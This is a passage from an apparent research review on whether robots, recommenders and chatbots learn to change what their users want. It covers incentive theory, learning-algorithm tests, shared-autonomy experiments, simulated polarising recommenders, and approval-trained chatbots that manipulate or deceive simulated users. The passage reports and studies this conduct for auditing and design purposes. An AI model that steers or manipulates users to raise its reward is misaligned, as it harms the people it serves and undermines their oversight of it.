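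Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in a version of the soup-making game *Overcooked*, where a robot tries to maximise its human partner's reward. The partner's taste for delivering onions rather than plates is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Each onion she delivers moves it to $\tfrac12(1+\theta)$ and each plate moves it to $\tfrac12\theta$, so a single onion takes somebody who cares only about plates from 0 to 0.5. She also cares about the score and will do whichever job is open to her. Because three onions can be delivered in the time one plate takes, a robot under real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she takes up onions and comes to like them. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep her from ever putting an onion in a pot, so that her taste doesn't shift towards onions, even when she is passing a pot anyway and adding the onion would raise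 the score.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the numbers are right, we can't conclude that Bob is better off converted, because that treats the scores of two different selves as amounts on one scale. In their example, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, yet a system maximising real-time reward influences her at every step but the last, because the changed self scores both options higher. A defender of real-time reward might say that the original Bob should have given conversion a larger penalty if he minded it so much, and a still larger one over a long horizon. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the disagreement would remain unresolved.

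An incentive that meets the definition isn't necessarily bad. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired person until she feels energetic and is glad of the nudging. Many people would want that. A designer can use the check to find out whether an objective favours changing the user, but whether the change is acceptable depends on facts outside the model.

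### How far ahead the system looks

Researchers have given conflicting advice about the optimisation horizon. Some recommend keeping it short, so that a system has no later reward to gain from changing anyone. Others have found incentives to influence users even at a horizon of one step, or have lengthened the horizon to remove such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, gives the influence more time to increase reward, and makes the optimisation take the influence's later downsides into account.

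One constructed example has all three. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Changing her takes two influencing actions, each with a reward of −10. After that, continued influence gives a reward of 9, then 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time.

| Horizon (steps) | Leaving her alone | Influencing her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | The system can't change her yet |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Influence is possible but doesn't pay |
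| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | The falling returns outweigh the gain |

A designer who ran the check only at 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive and miss the one that exists between 6 and 15 steps.

Clickbait is the standard counterexample to the idea that shorter horizons are safer. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a one-step horizon is rewarded only for the click, so it serves clickbait whenever the user still trusts it. With a longer horizon, the lost trust also lowers the system's total reward, and ordinary news does better. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. However, a system that plans for a fixed end date can still be expected to serve clickbait at the last step, because losing the user's trust no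 longer affects its reward. Carroll and colleagues add that a longer horizon might make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building an addictive habit, though they don't claim to have observed this.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always produces an incentive. The theorem covers a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two cognitive states, the original $\theta_A$ and a changed $\theta_B$. The person starts in $\theta_A$ and moves to $\theta_B$ only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and she can never move back. Define the long-run average of real-time reward as

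$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\text{real-time}}(\xi_{0:h} \mid \pi, s_0 = s, \theta_0 = \theta) .$$

Let $s'$ be the state just after the change, and let $\Pi_A$ be the set of policies that never change her. Theorem 1 states that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_B) \;-\; \max_{\pi_A \in \Pi_A} \bar r(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) \;>\; \epsilon$$

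for a positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the system can earn more per step on average from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, it will eventually pay to change her.

The proof relies on the change taking a fixed number of steps. Any reward the system loses during those steps is lost only once, so the average loss per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. The gain from having changed the user keeps growing by at least about $\epsilon$ per step. The influencing policy therefore overtakes each policy that leaves the user alone once the horizon is long enough. Only finitely many policies need comparing, so the longest of the required horizons works for all of them.

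The theorem applies narrowly, because people are not deterministic and many changes in them can be undone. Bob's case falls outside it because he reverts when the system stops, although the arithmetic works out the same way. The theorem also gives no prediction for a robot that places one object and then switches off, because the robot's long-run average reward is zero whatever the user wants. But if a robot arm is used every day, and a lasting change in its user saves it a little effort each session, the savings will eventually exceed any fixed amount of effort it took to change her.

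### Whether a learner acts on the incentive

All of this concerns the best possible policies, which real systems may never find. Tian and colleagues' Static Assist robot had a reward that favoured changing the user, but its model treated the user as unchanging, so it couldn't plan a change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this situation. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's incoming data caused by its own outputs, for example when recommendations alter who uses a site or what those users like. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would, given enough capacity and training, learn to cause the shift more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because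 the problem is too hard to learn.

Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A program that guesses above 0.5 gives up some accuracy now to make its future task easier.

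The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its reward at the next step by 1. The agent is trained to maximize only its present reward, so it should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, something in the training has let the later benefit affect what it learned.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning systems automatically. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and the measure of accuracy stayed the same, but a learner that had happened to make its later task easier scored well by the end of the interval, so the procedure copied it. Failures were more common with larger populations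 and shorter intervals.

Selection over a longer period explains only some of the failures, since population-based training also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues therefore tested Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with no tuning procedure and only the present reward counted. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. Cooperation then looks about as good as defection, although defecting earns a higher reward at any given step. So setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee that a system will act only for immediate reward.

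They then simulated a news recommender that learned to predict clicks. Each simulated user had interests and some loyalty to the site. Seeing an article on a topic always raised the user's interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and users' interests moved faster and further from where they began. The user base also changed faster, usually ending up as a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Because the simulation assumes that articles change people, some drift would occur with either method. Population-based training increased the drift, but only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, there was less drift with population-based training than with ordinary training.

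Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners train in parallel on separate copies of the environment and rotate between them. A learner that makes one environment easier soon leaves it, so another learner gets the benefit. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except that with ten learners and one-step intervals, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. It would also be awkward for a home robot, which would have to keep moving to a new user before it could benefit from having changed the last one.

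Repeated retraining can have a similar effect to tuning. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender of the kind YouTube described in 2016, which picked each video by how long it expected the session to last. It looked short-sighted because it chose one video at a time, but session length depends on everything the user and the recommender do afterwards. Engineers who keep retraining the predictor on data from its latest version are therefore using a standard reinforcement learning method, which converges on the best long-horizon policy if the predictions are accurate enough. Real predictions are rough, and real recommenders filter and reorder their results, so nobody knows how far this goes in practice. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest period covered by any of the metrics as the system's true horizon. For a robot, those metrics would include the ones its maker uses to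 choose between controllers. If a company tries ten controllers for a month each and keeps the one with the fewest corrections, the relevant horizon is a month, even if every controller plans only two seconds ahead.

Statisticians study a closely related problem called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a repeated cycle in which engineers optimise a model and deploying it then changes the data. A function called the distribution map gives the data that would result from deploying each possible model. If engineers score a model on the data its own deployment produces, the objective can reward changing people, because a model that makes them more predictable can score higher than one that represents them more accurately.

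### Reading incentives off a diagram

Calculating an optimal policy requires numbers that designers often lack. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a method that needs only a diagram of what affects what, called a causal influence diagram. It has one node for the system's decision, one or more for its reward (which they call utility), and others for the other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second.

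For a variable $X$, such as the user's opinion, they ask whether the system's decision affects its reward by way of $X$. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the total utility and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ the utility if $X$ alone behaved as though the decision had been $d$, with everything else following the actual policy. The system has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some decision $d$ and every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

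$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid o\,] \neq 0 ,$$

where $o$ is what the system observes before deciding. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and on from $X$ to the utility.

In the tray case, such a path exists:

robot's policy → arm's movement → user's goal → user's later commands → penalty for overriding her.

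Even without the penalty, the diagram allows an incentive to change the user's goal, because her commands still help move the arm and the arm's position still affects the reward. Yet a robot strong enough to cancel her commands would gain nothing from changing her goal. This is consistent with the theorem, under which a path means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce an incentive, and no set would if there were no path. The method is therefore best for showing that a design creates no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that it can't compare the strength of two incentives, that it handles only a single decision (which may be the choice of a whole policy), and that the designer must already know the causal structure.

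An auditor looking for an incentive to change users' opinions will miss it if the diagram of the recommender leaves those opinions out. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, start with the obvious diagram, which contains only the recommender's recorded state, its recommendations and its reward. They then imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because he saw friends in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for opinions, which the system never observes, and adding it reveals a path from recommendations through opinions to later clicks.

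A causal diagram covers slightly more cases than the conditions Sagheb and colleagues set for influence, because those conditions also require the robot's actions to affect the person's reward. For example, the diagram would cover a robot whose movements might change what somebody wants without first making her task easier or harder.

The diagrams also show precisely which incentives a short horizon removes. *MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to a method that optimises each step separately and adds an overseer's approval to the reward for that step. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while an agent trained by this method has a control incentive only over the current state and the current rewards, including the approval. If the overseer is also the user, the agent can still gain reward by influencing her approval of the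 current step, just as clickbait can influence a user within a single step.

The two definitions of an incentive differ on whether by-products count. Suppose an objective rewards a robot only for moving at random, and the random movements happen to unsettle the user's habits. This is an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because every optimal policy changes the user, but not under Everitt and colleagues', because nothing about the user affects the reward. Some research on safer objectives removes only the incentives that run through the user, assuming that accidental changes are usually less harmful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in general and point to a simulated recommender where it failed. Their broader definition is safer for an auditor who wants to know whether users will change. The diagram is more useful afterwards, for deciding which link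 to cut.

Neither method says what kind of change the user undergoes. A label reading "full" on the left tray could register as influence just as a slow shift in her tastes would. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, separate beliefs from preferences in a model that builds on the DR-MDP. It gives the probability of each combination of values at the next step, marked here with primes:

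$$P(x', \theta', b' \mid x, \theta, b, a, m) .$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ now covers only preferences, $b$ is what the person believes about the world, and $a$ is the system's action. The new term $m$ is how the system presents information and takes in commands, which designers and institutions control. On a robot arm, $m$ might include a light that shows when the robot is pulling, so that the user doesn't mistake its movements for her own. A designer could run the check with and without the light, keeping the reward the same, to see whether the incentive to change the user remains.

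Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and have not tested it on people. They also note that a system cannot observe $\theta$ or $b$ and has to infer both from what the person does and says. Carroll and colleagues' examples avoid this difficulty by assuming that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and how the person moves between them. For a real arm and its user, that information would have to come from experiments.

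## Testing whether assistive robots change what people choose

Experiments with real users show that a robot's movements can change which object a person goes for. Researchers need a separate test to find out whether the person still prefers the new object once the robot stops helping.

### What a good test needs

To test the tray task with real users, a researcher has to know which tray each user wanted before the robot began to help. Some people change their minds anyway, so the researcher also needs a comparison group that does the same task with a robot that only follows commands or stays still. This group stands in for the no-action baseline, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the robot's influence.

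Asking a participant which tray she wants can change her answer. She may not have cared until someone asked, and once she has named the left tray, she may stick with it to look consistent. Researchers could instead infer which tray she wants from something she does anyway, such as where she looks, though they will make more mistakes. Or they could ask only half the participants and check whether they behave differently from the rest.

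After that, the robot has to stop helping and she has to choose again, ideally on another day with nobody watching. *The Many Varieties of Conformity*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes public compliance, where only behaviour changes, from private acceptance, where the person's opinion changes too. Going back to the left-hand tray would suggest compliance, but staying with the right-hand one wouldn't show whether her preferences had changed. *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) draws on a theory in which people weigh truth, trust and social solidarity when deciding whether to conform. Her wish to get along with the robot should fade when it is gone, but she could still believe it was correct and keep choosing the same tray without any change in what she wants.

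An experiment that explicitly rewards a robot for influencing people can show that people are open to influence, but not that a robot with an ordinary task reward would influence them.

### The two bottles

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, came closest to this design. They had 51 people use a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles off a table. After some practice, each participant said which bottle the arm should take first. The experimenters then set the robot to treat the other bottle as the better one to take first, to mimic a case where, for example, one bottle is heavier and should go in the bin first. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table and neither was actually better, but participants who switched may have assumed that the robot knew of an advantage.

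The robot treated the user's joystick commands as evidence of the user's goal and controlled all of the arm's movements itself. A robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle could therefore have ignored the user, so Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty for each step in which the robot headed for a different bottle from the user's. The reward was 11 for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the user's, minus 0.32 for each step of disagreement.

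The robot isn't directly rewarded for changing people's minds, and the penalty in its reward works much like the one for overriding the user in the tray simulation. But its designers intended it to guide people towards a better strategy, sometimes against their own preference, and gave it a model of how people switch strategies.

That model rests on one number, the user's adaptability $a$, which is the probability that she switches to the goal the robot appears to be pursuing. If $m_H$ is the bottle she is aiming for and $m_R$ is the one the robot seems to be heading for, her next goal $m_H'$ follows

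$$P(m_H' \mid a, m_H, m_R) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } m_H' = m_R \\ 1-a & \text{if } m_H' = m_H . \end{cases}$$

A user with $a = 0$ never switches, and one with $a = 1$ switches as soon as she sees where the robot is going. In the model, she judges this from the robot's latest movement alone. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that this short memory was enough, because most participants who switched were reacting to what the robot had just done.

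Because $a$ is unknown at the start, the robot assigns a probability to each of five possible values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). It updates these probabilities along with its estimate of the user's goal. Low values become more probable if the arm moves right and the user keeps pushing the joystick left, and high values become more probable if she follows the arm.

Some movements, such as moving the arm straight ahead, don't reveal which bottle the robot is going to. The model scales the penalty by how likely the user is to think the robot is heading for the other bottle. When both bottles seem equally likely to her, the penalty for a step is 0.16 instead of 0.32. Such a step is also half as likely to change her mind, but it still brings the arm closer to the robot's bottle.

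### Which users the robot pushes

A simplified calculation with these rewards shows when it pays to keep pushing. Suppose the robot knows the user's adaptability, its goal is obvious to her, and there is no limit on the number of steps. If she switches with probability $a$ at each step, the robot can expect $1/a$ steps of disagreement. Pushing then earns $11 - 0.32/a$ on average, while following her earns 10. Pushing is better when

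$$11 - \frac{0.32}{a} > 10, \qquad \text{that is, when } a > 0.32 .$$

For a user with an adaptability of 0.25, pushing earns the robot a reward of 9.72, less than following her choice would, so it follows her. For a user with an adaptability of 0.5, pushing earns 10.36, so the robot pushes. Easily led users therefore get the bottle they first asked for less often than stubborn users do, even though the reward values their choices equally. An auditor who looks only at the average user would miss this difference.

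The designer's numbers determine which users count as easily led. The threshold is the cost of one step of disagreement divided by how much more the robot's bottle is worth than the user's. Doubling the cost would raise the threshold to 0.64. If the difference in value were only 0.3, the threshold would be above 1 and the robot would not push any user.

The robot's best choice also depends on how many steps are left. Three steps of disagreement lose it 0.96 points, less than the 1 point at stake, so a robot three steps from its bottle scores higher by finishing the job whatever the user wants. Something similar happened in simulations that Nikolaidis and colleagues ran before the experiment. Simulated users with an adaptability of 0 sometimes still ended up at the robot's bottle, because they began by steering straight ahead and the arm was almost there by the time the robot had inferred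 that they were stubborn.

### What people did with the bottles

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared three robots. The adapting robot used the full model and worked with 16 people. The following robot worked with 17 people, estimating which bottle each person wanted and helping them reach it. The fixed robot worked with 18 people and went to its own bottle whatever they did. Everyone did the task three times.

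With the adapting robot, 12 of the 16 people switched at least once to the bottle they had not originally chosen, and nine did so in the final trial. With the following robot, only two of 17 ever switched. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experimenters asked people why they had switched, and only one gave a reason unrelated to the robot. This is good evidence that the robot's behaviour changed what people did.

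This result is much weaker evidence about what participants wanted. They had chosen only which of two bottles should go first, and few people would care about that. Many may have switched because either order would clear the table. The experimenters had also told users of both the adapting and the following robot that it "has a mind of its own" and might not obey them. Both groups heard this warning, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have made people more willing to go along when the arm didn't obey. Three of the 12 who switched had gone back to their original choice by the last trial. A fourth trial with the following robot would have shown how many of the other nine would do the same.

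Participants also rated their trust in the robot. The adapting robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from the following robot. The groups were too small to show that people trusted the two equally, but the result suggests that an auditor relying on trust ratings could easily miss an influence that reached three quarters of the users. People trusted the fixed robot less than the adapting one ($p = 0.010$), but they hadn't heard the warning that the robot might ignore their commands, which could explain part of the gap.

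### Moving before the person has chosen

The participants with the bottles had stated a choice before the robot moved, but in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) tested people who were still deciding. Their robot gave anticipatory assistance, which means predicting what someone will ask for and starting to move before they ask. In their example, a smoothie-making robot reaches for the banana flavouring while the customer is thinking about a real banana, and the customer must then decide whether to correct it.

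In the experiment, 99 people each picked a sweet from one of three bins, and a robot arm handed them the bin. In a practice round and a second round, the arm stayed still until they pressed a button. In the third round, the arm moved before the button press for 66 people, towards the bin they seemed to like most for 33 of them and the bin they seemed to like least for the other 33. For the remaining 33 people, it again waited for the button. The movements followed a script and the robot had no reward to maximise, so the experiment tested for by-products of helpful movement.

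Newman and colleagues tried not to draw attention to the choice. They estimated each person's favourite from their gaze, using a discreet eye tracker made for computer screens rather than a head-worn one. They advertised the study as a "handover game" and didn't ask about people's reasons until it ended. Participants kept the sweets, which gave them a reason to pick the one they wanted. Most did not know the brand, and before the third round the experimenters replaced the kinds each person had already picked. Nobody saw the early movement more than once, so it was always new.

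The movement had no significant effect on what people chose. When the arm moved towards their predicted favourite, 14 of 33 people took it, compared with 11 of 33 when the arm stayed still ($p = 0.612$). Moving towards the predicted least favourite made no significant difference either ($p = 0.751$). People accepted the robot's suggestion more often when it was their predicted favourite than their predicted least favourite ($p = 0.028$), but we would expect that even if everyone ignored the arm.

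Early movement may still have an effect. With 33 people in each group, the experiment had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one third to two thirds, and would usually have missed a much smaller one. The gaze predictions were also poor. In the second round they were right 44 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing, and in the third round they were no better than guessing for people whose robot arm stayed still. Some of these people may not have been choosing by taste. One reported taking a sweet from each position to test how well the arm could reach.

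Newman and colleagues later trained a better predictor on the data they had collected. It was right 54 per cent of the time in the second round, but using it did not change their results. Its accuracy reached about 90 per cent only in the last second and a half before people pressed the button, which leaves little time for a robot that is supposed to move first. Hiding the measurement avoided one problem, but it left the researchers without a reliable record of what people wanted beforehand.

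The written comments suggest that some people reacted to the robot. One person felt that it "wanted" the middle bin and reported changing their choice of bin as a result. Another briefly considered giving up their favourite because the arm had moved to it, but kept it to make the robot's job easier. If some people follow the arm and others avoid it, the effects can partly cancel out in a group average.

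### Different commands, same goal

A person's commands can change a great deal while her goal stays the same. But most shared autonomy systems infer the goal from the commands, assuming that people steer the same way with or without help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested this assumption in two experiments.

In one study, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into bubbles on a screen. They played once without help, once with software that supplied half of each movement, and once with software in full control, where the keys affected only its estimate of which bubble they wanted. The more help people had, the more bubbles they popped. With half control, many stopped aiming precisely and steered towards groups of bubbles, leaving the fine movements to the software. With the software in full control, ten described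 pressing keys more or less at random and eight said they gave little input. The software still treated their key presses as evidence of what they wanted, although their goal had not changed. A robot's estimate of a user's goal can therefore match her recent commands but be of little use to an auditor trying to learn about her.

In the other experiment, Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited 30 passers-by to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The software mixed each person's commands equally with a pull towards one of three empty points around the cups. People still got a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts. Those who had struggled most then tried an easier version, in which the arm moved more slowly and their commands had 80 per cent of the control, and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Participants improved with practice ($p < 0.03$). Some moved the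 arm about to see how it responded before trying for a cup, and others looked for places where it would hover steadily.

Unlike the simulated users in the tray task, who took any movement of the arm as evidence of what they themselves wanted, the passers-by treated the pull as a property of the machine and corrected for it. This is some evidence against the simulated learning rule, but it is limited because nobody had a reason to want an empty point in space. In the bottle experiment, the alternative was as good as people's first choice, and most of them took it at least once. People may resist a pull towards something useless but give in to one towards something just as good as their first choice. The two experiments also used different robots and instructions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

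Aronson and Short's findings leave designers without a dependable model of the assisted user. In *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024), they respond by modeling the assistance itself as a dynamical system, so they can study the user's experience without first assuming how she will behave.

### What people notice

The live experiment by Tian and colleagues gives auditors reason to doubt that users can report when a robot has changed them. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, guided a robot arm round four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The experimenters had programmed the arm to drift to one side. Each participant worked with one robot that taught them about the drift and another that left them to learn alone, and the drift went in a different direction each time. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would learn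 to correct for it sooner. It planned this with a model of learning that the researchers had fitted to 12 other people.

People gave better commands with the teaching robot ($p = 0.001$), but in a questionnaire they did not report performing significantly better ($p = 0.689$) or understanding the arm significantly better ($p = 0.299$). Tian and colleagues suggest that people had too little time with each robot to notice, since each attempt lasted about a minute. With ten respondents, the questionnaire could also have missed a modest difference. Nobody received a new goal. The researchers measured the commands while the robot was still teaching, so we don't know whether the improvement lasted.

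Users may notice a loss of control more easily than a change in their goals. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that higher levels of assistance reduced people's sense of agency, the feeling that they are causing what happens. This could alert a user that the robot arm is doing much of the steering, but it wouldn't tell her whether her goal had changed.

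People notice more when a robot makes its intentions visible. In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) had 30 people walk to one of four points in a room to hand an object to a mobile robot. The robot predicted where each person was going, then steered for a position between that point and the one closest to itself, so that its movement alone would suggest the closer one. In 54 per cent of the trials they analysed, people set off towards one point but ended up at another that the robot was heading for. In 30 per cent, the robot gave way and met the person where she was going, and in the remaining 16 per cent it slowed down and asked her to choose.

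Participants said that this robot influenced their decisions more than two others that only reacted to them or predicted their path. One said they first thought it was going to the wrong place, then realised it was giving directions. Trials with this robot took 8.3 seconds longer on average, yet people rated its contribution highly. Bo and colleagues had designed the robot to guide people. They had also told participants which points to walk to, so people who changed course were departing from an instruction rather than from a preference of their own. The experiment shows that people can recognise a suggestion in a robot's path and often follow it, but it does not settle whether showing them the suggestion amounts to getting their consent.

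### Whether the influence lasts

Influence on behaviour can wear off within a single session. Sagheb and colleagues saw this in a driving simulation where each participant met a self-driving car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers explicitly rewarded the car for slowing the human driver down, as well as for avoiding collisions, so the results are relevant here only to how long influence lasts.

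The car planned as though people would respond the same way every time, but their responses changed. By the last encounters, the online participants passed it more often and the drivers got further along the road (both $p < 0.001$). The drivers had practised until they scored like experts, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. At the roundabout, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, so the car had little influence to lose.

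A drone experiment by Sagheb and colleagues comes closer to implicit influence. Eleven people carried blocks across a room while the drone flew back and forth across their path. The drone was rewarded for flying fast and avoiding collisions, so it earned more when people let it go first. When it used a standard planner, people seemed to insist on going first more often as they learned when it would back off. With that planner, the drone spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.09$).

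Newman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. A moving robot led about two thirds of the 15 participants to change what they set out to do, but it had less effect as they got used to it.

The influence lasted longer when people couldn't learn the robot's habits. A second drone, which was also rewarded for keeping people unsure of its aims, spent less time backing off than the standard one. In a further driving study with 20 people, Sagheb and colleagues used a car that tracked how each driver's responses were changing. The car was still slowing drivers down after 30 encounters in each setting, and drivers found it harder to predict than the other cars. An auditor therefore can't assume that users will come to resist a robot that keeps learning about them.

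Even this more durable influence is weak evidence that the drivers' preferences changed. They earned points for progress throughout and probably wanted to get ahead as much at the end as at the beginning, but they slowed down because the car was in the way.

None of these experiments shows a lasting change in what anyone prefers. The bottle experiment comes closest, because people made their own choice before the robot acted and a comparison group did the same task with a robot that followed their choices. But it had no retest. Nikolaidis and colleagues could easily have invited everyone back the next day, given them all the robot that followed their choices, and asked again which bottle should go first. A harder test would use something people have reason to care about, such as where they keep their medicines.

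## Testing for preference change in recommenders and chatbots

To establish implicit influence in a recommender or chatbot, researchers have to show both that training on an ordinary reward produces a system that influences its users and that this influence changes real people. Most studies address only one of these claims. Some train a system on clicks or approval from simulated users, while others measure effects on real people but use an assistant that the researchers deliberately slanted.

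### Simulated users of recommenders

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for predicting how a new recommender would affect its users before it is released. The method needs only the lists of items each user saw and the item she chose from each list, which a platform already has.

Their user model describes a user's preferences as a list of numbers $u$ and each item as a list $x$ of the same length. The value she gets from an item is $u^\top x$, and she is more likely to choose items she values:

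$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, u^\top x} .$$

Here $s$ is the list she is offered, $P(s=x)$ is how common item $x$ is in that list, and $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks what she values. Tian and colleagues made much the same assumption about the user of their robot arm.

Since nobody can observe $u$, Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate it from a user's past lists and choices. As with the user model for the robot arm, training favours estimates that make the user's actual next choice likely. To forecast the effect of an untried recommender, they had it offer a list to this model, drew a choice at random using the probabilities from the formula, added both to the user's history and repeated these steps. They ran this simulation many times to forecast how a whole population's preferences would change.

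To check the forecasts, the researchers needed users whose true preferences they knew, so they wrote a program to simulate them. The simulation followed an economic theory in which people drift towards convenient preferences, weighing the satisfaction they expect from new tastes against their current ones. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near two other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

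Carroll and colleagues then trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. They scored the items that users chose in three ways:

| Preferences used to score the items | One-step recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
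| Preferences they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The random recommendations serve as the no-action baseline. The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by gathering users in one small region of the circle, where they chose things they would otherwise have disliked. The one-step recommender moved users in the same way, but much less.

The transformer's preference estimates were less reliable than the ranking they produced. When Carroll and colleagues used them in place of the true preferences, the long-horizon recommender's score rose from −1.09 to 2.05, which hid most of the problem. The estimates still correctly ranked it below a recommender trained with a penalty on preference shifts. A designer could therefore use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but shouldn't rely on it to show that either is harmless.

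They acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real users may change in more complicated ways, such as by changing their beliefs about the world. "Preference" in this model means whatever explains a user's choice at that moment, so a passing mood counts as much as a settled value.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn by itself to polarise users in order to get more clicks. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Each time a partisan user saw an article from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on articles from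 their own side, up to 75 per cent. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views can polarise people on social media.

The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to identify a user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her articles from the other side, even though she rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed her articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, including some whose click rates had not appeared in training. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked.

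Kasirzadeh and Evans decide whether a recommender is exploiting its users in this way by comparing it with the recommender that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Any difference in what the two would recommend comes from the system's ability to change people. This comparison leaves out by-products, which the no-action baseline includes.

A much simpler recommender, which recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks without the polarising strategy. Even so, the trained recommender arrived at that strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training. This is worrying if it means a system will manipulate people for almost no gain. But the small gain also fits the Effective Altruism Forum post's argument that noise would obscure such an advantage on a real platform.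 Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated world had three actions and five kinds of user, and they deliberately used a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, unlike the algorithms large platforms use.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Training on user approval is a borderline case between implicit and explicit influence. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is not rewarded for persuasion, but the user rates a reply after reading it, so anything in the reply that changes her mind can also change the rating. Her judgement is the whole reward, whereas the user's goal in the tray case affected only part of the robot's reward. As with final reward, the system has already influenced the user by the time she gives her rating.

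A chatbot can win a user's approval by agreeing with what she already thinks, or by changing what she thinks until she likes the reply. Only the second requires influencing her, although agreeing with her may also change her as a side effect.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found both strategies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

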